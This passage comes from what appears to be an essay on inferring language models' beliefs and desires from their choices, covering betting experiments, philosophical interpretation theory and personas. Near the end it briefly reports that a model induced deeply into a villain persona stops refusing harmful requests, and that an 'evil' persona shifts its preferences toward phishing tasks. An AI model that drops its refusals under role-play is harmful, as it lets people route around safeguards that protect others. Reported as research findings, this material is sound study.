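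In a stricter test, the researchers predicted decisions in a framing or domain they hadn't used to fit the formula. They had to assume that each instruction moves the model's threshold by the same amount as it would for an agent that values every point equally. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, even when both the framing and the domain were new. Predictions for weaker models got significantly worse. When the researchers inferred z from the probability answers instead of from other decisions, predictions for new domains also explained less of the variance in Werewolf.

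### How much the formula contributes

If the formula could take any form, a single number could explain all of a model's decisions. We could write its 13 yes-or-no decisions as the digits of one number, such as 0.0110100111010, and choose a formula that recovers each decision from its digit. The result therefore depends on requiring each decision to become more likely as z rises.

The exact shape of the relationship matters much less. Smolin and Wilder replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible rising curve, and separately added a second hidden number, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions. The accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from the logistic formula, but these checks don't show that the hidden number is a credence. A score for how suspicious a player seems could also predict a model's answers, if every answer rose with it.

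The scale of z comes from another assumption, that a model's numerical estimates equal z on average. If a model systematically exaggerated its credences, z would be exaggerated too. With flexible curves, we could stretch the scale of z and adjust the curves so that the predictions stay the same.

The instructed payoffs provide some independent evidence about the scale. A model that valued every point equally and stated twice the credence it acted on would accept the four-to-one bet only when it stated a probability of at least 40 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the most capable of the three models whose thresholds the researchers illustrate, the fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three framings, which counts against such exaggeration. Weaker models often required a higher credence to accept a bet than to act in another framing with the same instructed threshold. This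 could be risk aversion or a failure to follow the instructions.

Even Terra's thresholds don't settle the scale, because the same ambiguity arises here as with the man betting on his wife's operation. A model may state odds twice as high as those it acts on, but also value a point twice as much if the event happens. Its bets would then switch at exactly the instructed thresholds. The design can exclude the hypothesis that one credence explains all of a weak model's answers, but it can exclude particular numbers only if we assume that points are worth the same whether or not the event happens.

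### Branching after partial reasoning

A model may also reach different credences in different conversations about the same case. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without giving a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case and then asked for a probability five times after each one.

Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike. On average, the choice of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's estimates for a given case. Decisions and estimates also usually predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. They still predicted each other better than chance when the reasoning differed, so the conversations had something in common.

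For these two models, the credence depends partly on the conversation. This is another possible explanation for the failures in the medical settings. Yamin and colleagues asked for estimates and diagnoses in separate conversations, so a model could have acted on one credence and stated another, even if it was consistent within each conversation.

### Utilities from stated chances

If we accept a model's stated credences, we can use its decisions to work out its utilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, but every model overestimated its chances.

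For each level of accumulated profit w, they found the threshold that best separated the estimates for accepted contracts from those for rejected ones. At a threshold of t, the agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

t · u(w + 1) + (1 − t) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

Rearranging this shows that the next dollar is worth (1 − t)/t times as much as the last one. If the threshold is 0.6 both at zero and at a profit of $1, and the first dollar of profit has utility 1, then the second has utility 0.67, and losing a dollar from zero lowers utility by 1.5. By this measure, every model was risk averse at every level of profit.

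Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances the models stated. They cite the fact that all the derived utilities rise with profit, but any thresholds between 0 and 1 would give this result, because (1 − t)/t is then always positive. They also found that a threshold correctly classified nearly all the decisions. This is more informative, but if a model accepted 95 per cent of contracts, a threshold below all its estimates would classify 95 per cent of its decisions correctly.

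The finding of risk aversion depends on the model's estimates matching the credences it acts on. If a model states 60 per cent when the credence it acts on is 50 per cent, a stated threshold of 60 per cent means that it values every dollar equally. After experiencing some failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts but lowered its estimates only a little. The researchers attribute this to high risk aversion, but its credence may instead have fallen further than its estimates did. The design can't rule out that all the stated chances are too high, though it can rule out stated chances that don't separate accepted from rejected contracts.

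A follow-up to the medical study has the same limitation. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues take the model's stated credences as given and estimate how it weighs missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals. For example, if a model starts diagnosing illness at a stated credence of 25 per cent, it must treat a missed illness as three times as bad as a false alarm. But if the credence it acts on at that point is 50 per cent, it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

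They also found that all the models had trouble both describing the costs that best explained their decisions and adopting other costs on request. The first finding might overstate the models' lack of self-knowledge. If the models' stated credences are distorted, the estimated costs are wrong, and a correct description of the real costs would look like a mistake.

### Utilities fixed by the experimenter

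An experimenter who specifies the costs can rule out some credences, provided that the model adopts those costs. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models data from which they could work out the true probability of an outcome. The models estimated this probability and, in separate conversations, made decisions at nine cost ratios, with best thresholds of 10, 20, and so on up to 90 per cent. A model that predicts the outcome at the 30 per cent threshold but not at the 40 per cent one must have a credence between those values.

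The researchers also separated losses due to wrong estimates from losses due to decisions that didn't match the estimates. Suppose the true probability is 0.3, the loss from a false alarm is 2 and the loss from a missed case is 8. The expected loss is 1.4 from predicting the outcome and 2.4 from not predicting it. A model that estimates 0.15 should not predict the outcome, since its estimate is below the threshold of 0.2. If it predicts the outcome anyway, its expected loss is 1 lower than if it had followed its estimate, which may mean that it acted on a different credence from the one it reported.

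With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 made no errors of either kind on the simplest problems. Without reasoning, many of its decisions didn't match its estimates, but it didn't necessarily have a second credence. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities directly, it still chose the wrong action in 10 to 13 per cent of cases, so some of the mismatch probably came from difficulty applying the costs. In another experiment, they trained the small model Qwen3-8B to make better decisions, and its decisions improved much more than its stated estimates. This suggests that a model can learn to decide well without relying on the probabilities it reports.

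We can't always tell whether a model's utilities reflect the penalties it is given for errors. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often expressed their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. The models may have acted on the credences they stated, but only if their utilities didn't reflect those penalties.

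An experimenter can try to read a credence from a model's internal states instead of asking the model for it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with three open models that played repeated games for points against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They trained a probe, a simple program, to predict the opponent's strategy from these states. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to the probe's prediction would have earned more points than the model's own play. The model's stated beliefs would also have supported better play.

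If the models' utilities depended only on points, neither credence explains their moves. But the researchers trained the probe to predict the opponent's true strategy, so it shows what information the internal states contain, whether or not the model uses it. When they shifted the internal states towards a different opponent strategy, the model's play changed in the expected direction in only about 70 per cent of games, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

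## What the remaining ambiguity means for claims about belief and desire

When a credence function and a utility function together explain every choice in a language model's record, other pairs usually explain the same choices. Philosophers disagree about what this implies for the claim that the model believes and wants what any one of these pairs describes.

### The argument from holism

In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents were software agents run by a language model. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) recounts that this agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. It seems to have wanted a party and believed that invitations would bring guests. But an agent that wanted company, and believed that people enjoy talking about parties,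 might have done the same.

The example illustrates an argument with three premises:

1. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.
2. Choices therefore reveal what an agent wants only in combination with what it believes, and what it believes only in combination with what it wants.
3. A finite record of choices fits many combinations of beliefs and wants.

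The conclusion is that the record of choices doesn't determine what the agent wants. Philosophers call the second premise holism because it means we have to interpret an agent's beliefs and desires together.

The first premise, that wanting something means being disposed to bring it about, removes one ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann described a person who always plans to fail and pursues the opposite of what that person wants. If the premise is true, nobody could have such desires. But it may be too narrow, since it leaves out wishes about things the agent can't influence. The premise also affects which choices an observer needs to see. The observer couldn't learn from any bet that the man whose wife needs an operation wants her to live, but might learn it if he paid for a better surgeon.

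All the fitting pairs may agree on some of what the agent wants, so the conclusion is too broad. For instance, on every pair that fitted the two bets on the weather, the agent valued €100 at least twice as much as €40. Concluding that there is no fact about the rest requires another premise, that nothing except the record of choices could make one of the fitting pairs the right one.

### Choices that nobody offered

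One reply is that the ambiguity is only the observer's ignorance, because the agent is also disposed to choose in particular ways between options nobody has offered it. After learning that everyone would come to the party uninvited, the agent in Smallville could stay at home if it wanted a party, but would still go out if it wanted company. The agent that bet on the weather might have a credence in rain of either 0.4 or 0.1. Given a choice between winning €100 if it rains and a one-in-four chance of winning €100 in a lottery, it would bet on rain if its credence were 0.4 and choose the lottery if it were 0.1.

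In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in other circumstances, and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine the rest, not how a real observer could work it out.

The reply works for ambiguities that more questions would remove, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that even complete dispositions can leave an agent's beliefs undetermined. They use Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent ranks propositions instead of acts. Their agent, Karla, considers two propositions. The first is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and the second is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen.

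Suppose Karla especially likes snow in London, so the first proposition has desirability 1 and the second 0.2. Her credences are 0.2 in the first and 0.25 in the second. If we apply the earlier formula with c = 1/2, the credences become 0.3 and 0.275. As long as nothing has a desirability of −2 or less, the new description gives the same preference ranking of all propositions. Her complete preferences therefore don't reveal which of the two she thinks more likely.

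Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate the point when they claim that such reversals are possible for almost any two propositions that matter to Karla. If she didn't care where it snowed, the two propositions would be equally desirable, and changing the description would not change which was likelier. Because c is limited, there may also be large differences in credence that no change of description can reverse.

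They also argue that some of the existing theories that yield a single ranking of beliefs rely on information that an interpreter couldn't get from physical facts, and that others set conditions that no ordinary agent meets. For example, few people have the unlimited desires that make credences unique in Jeffrey's theory, and it would be odd if only people with such desires had beliefs.

Language models raise a different difficulty. A network assigns a probability to every possible answer to every prompt, so there is a fact about how it would respond to questions nobody has asked. But many of these dispositions conflict. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B's aversion to risk almost disappeared when Buchanan and Foster changed the layout of the question. If we add a model's answers in every wording and order to its record, there may be no fitting pair. Defenders of the reply must then explain why the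 model's answers in one wording reveal its desires better than its answers in another.

### Charity and interpretationism

Lewis uses more than Karl's choices to attribute beliefs and desires to him. His "Rationalization Principle" requires us to attribute beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour maximize expected utility. His "Principle of Charity" requires us to attribute beliefs that Karl ought to have, given his evidence, and basic values not too unlike ours. Four more principles concern Karl's language.

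We can use the principle of charity to choose between credence-utility pairs that fit the same choices. For example, the husband's bets fit a credence of 2/3 that his wife will live, but they also fit a credence of 1/2 if he would enjoy money half as much without her. If his doctors have told him that half of patients like her survive, and he has no reason to doubt them, the second description is more charitable.

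Hattiangadi and Stefánsson cite Eriksson and Hájek (2007) for the objection that charity depends on the interpreter. Three people with different beliefs, desires and evidence would interpret Karla charitably in three different ways. Lewis's more careful version partly answers this. It allows Karla's beliefs to differ from ours, as long as some common method of learning would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly hers from hers. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that to apply this version, we must know what Karla takes her evidence to be and what she thought likely beforehand. In the husband's case, we would have to know that he believed his doctors.

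Lewis also allows that different training may give someone a different method of learning and different basic values. A language model's training is very unlike any human upbringing, so we have less reason to expect the principle of charity to identify its beliefs and desires correctly.

Another objection, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson take from Meacham and Weisberg (2011), applies even if only one pair of credence and utility functions fits the agent's preferences. A representation theorem proves that we can represent an agent as having certain credences and utilities, but not that the agent has them. As Zynda showed, the same preferences fit degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10.

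Interpretationists reply that having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable in this way. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasize that this requires neither consciousness nor any particular inner state, so even very simple creatures could qualify. Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions from a single hidden number, and on this view their success is evidence that capable models have beliefs, not merely that they act as if they did. But if two pairs of credences and utilities predict an agent's behaviour equally well, the definition doesn't determine which is correct.

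### Indeterminate and imprecise attitudes

An agent's attitudes may be indeterminate wherever the fitting pairs of credences and utilities disagree. Lewis writes that "where determination by P leaves off, there indeterminacy begins", with P standing for all the physical facts about Karl.

We can't apply this idea directly to a finite record. The agent that made two bets on the weather could have any credence in rain above 0 and up to 0.5. If it then chooses a bet on rain over a lottery with a one-in-four chance, the range shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.5. This choice may only have revealed a belief that the agent already had, whereas if its credence had been indeterminate throughout the first range, offering the choice would have made its belief more precise. Whether the credence is indeterminate depends on what all the facts about the agent leave open, which a short record can't show.

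An agent may still have an imprecise credence, described by a set of numbers such as everything from 0.3 to 0.5. Forced choices don't reveal this, but we could look for it by letting the agent keep what it has. We give the agent a bet on rain and offer to exchange the bet for a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the same prize. On another occasion, we give it the lottery and offer the bet. An agent with a precise credence should accept one of these exchanges unless its credence is exactly 0.4, whereas an agent with an imprecise credence may refuse both, even when the lottery's chance is changed to 35 or 45 per cent. The agent might refuse because it dislikes exchanges, so we should check that it would exchange €40 for €41.

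Lewis distinguishes two ways attitudes could be indeterminate. In the first, no interpretation satisfies all the principles, and different compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Lewis accepts that this happens. In the second, two different sets of beliefs and desires both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that this was possible, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

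Donald Davidson, who had earlier measured students' utilities with the ZOJ die, tolerated more indeterminacy. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, he compared this indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. The comparison works for the zero and unit of utility, but not for the husband's credence, because whether the husband expects his wife to live is a substantive question even if we can't answer it from his bets.

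Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there are facts about what people believe. If Karla thinks that snow and success are more likely to occur together in Copenhagen than in London, they argue, an interpretation that leaves this open has missed a fact about her. But we could also ask her what she thinks. Lewis counts what people say as part of the behaviour to explain, so an observer who considers only bets and rankings ignores some of the evidence.

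For language models, much of the indeterminacy may be the kind that Lewis accepts. On Ajayi's ladders, no utility function fits all of a model's choices, but many fit most of them. A researcher who estimates the model's utilities selects one of these functions, and weighing the errors differently could select another. If every function that fits well ranks two outcomes the same way, we can reasonably say that the model prefers one to the other. If they disagree, the model may have no definite preference, in which case testing more choices wouldn't reveal one.

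### Looking inside the agent

A third reply is that inner states settle what an agent believes and wants, and choices are only evidence of them. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, while Lewis's also knows what happens inside the agent. Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that record an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. Finding out which concepts are active wouldn't be enough, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has begun or may have the goal of starting one.

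*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes inner states that seem to play such roles. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the line, and this representation influenced the words that followed. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of activity that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant role, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email.

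Examining an agent's inner states could in principle separate its credences from its utilities. Suppose we find one state that seems to be its credence in rain and another that seems to be its utility for €100. Changing the credence state should affect whether the agent bets €100 on rain or on dry weather, but not whether it prefers a sure €40 to a lottery with a stated chance of €100. Changing the utility state should affect the choice between the €40 and the lottery, but not the choice between the two bets, as long as the agent still wants the money. If we found this pattern across many bets, we would have good reason to attribute one particular pair of credences and utilities to the agent. But a network might compute the value of each bet without having separate states for credence and utility.

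This test still depends on choices, because we identify a state as a credence by its effect on bets. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that interpreting inner states in general requires behavioural evidence. Even when an agent's goals are written down, as in Smallville, we would have to delete the line about the party and see whether the agent still invited people to learn whether that line affected its choices.

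In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet key conditions in several theories of representation. But they find the evidence inconclusive overall, including on whether models have robust dispositions to act.

### Whose choices are they?

All three replies assume that we know which agent made the choices. For a person this is usually obvious, but a language model answers questions in many separate conversations. We could treat the agent as the trained network, as each individual conversation, or as a persona, a character with fairly stable values that the model may adopt in many conversations.

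Two consistent agents can look like one inconsistent agent if we pool their choices. Suppose one persona ranks a concert above a film and a film above a museum, while another ranks the museum first, the concert second and the film last. The first persona picks the concert over the film and the film over the museum. The second picks the museum over the concert. Together, these three choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

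If we separate the answers by persona, each record is consistent but smaller. The first persona's two answers still determine its ranking of the three outings. The second persona's single answer leaves three of the six possible rankings open. Neither record could have contained a cycle, because neither includes all three questions.

Pooling can also make disagreement look like indifference. If a model always prefers the concert in half of its conversations and always prefers the film in the other half, the combined choice rate is 50 per cent for each.

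However, positing several agents explains inconsistency too easily, because two consistent agents can account for any record of strict choices between pairs of options. We can attribute a choice to the first agent if the chosen option comes earlier in the alphabet than the rejected one, and to the second if it comes later. The first agent's choices then fit a preference for alphabetical order, and the second's fit the reverse. Even a model that answered at random would pass as two consistent agents. To test whether two personas gave the answers, we need a way to tell which persona gave each answer without looking at the option chosen.

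Research on personas may provide a way to sort a model's answers into groups, so that researchers could test each group for consistency. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and measured their internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how close they were to the model's usual role as an assistant, and researchers could use this measure to sort the answers. It is less clear where one persona ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin think there are probably distinct regions for the assistant and for an "evil" persona, but they call the evidence partial.

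Goldstein and Lederman conclude that simple sets of beliefs and desires don't predict a whole network's behaviour well, but do predict its behaviour within a conversation. They say that a model in a conversation tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues goals set by the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin object that a model's character can change during a conversation even when nobody tells it to, and suggest that personas would allow better predictions. Gilg's findings support separating personas, because the pattern that tracks liking became strong for phishing when the model adopted an evil persona. Pooling that persona's task choices with the assistant's would combine two very different sets of preferences.

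An experimenter can get many answers from a single conversation by copying it and asking a different question in each copy, as Smolin and Wilder did after partial reasoning. Each answer then shows what the agent was disposed to do at that point in the original conversation, unaffected by the other questions. The copies begin to differ once they answer, so the experimenter has to ask each new question in a fresh copy of the original.

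In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) raise the further possibility that the choices reveal the desires of someone playing a character. In their example, Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The Queen's choices fit the beliefs and desires of a ruthless queen, but they also fit Roberta's desire to play the part well and her beliefs about what the Queen would do. Keeling and Street prefer the second explanation because it requires no minds beyond those of the people at the table. For language models, however, they argue that the character itself can have beliefs and desires, and they reject the parallel view that a model with a mind plays a character without one.

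An observer can tell a player from a character only by choices on which the two would differ. Beckmann and Butlin report one such case. An assistant playing the villain Voldemort refuses harmful requests, as it normally would. When researchers induce the character more deeply, the model stops refusing.
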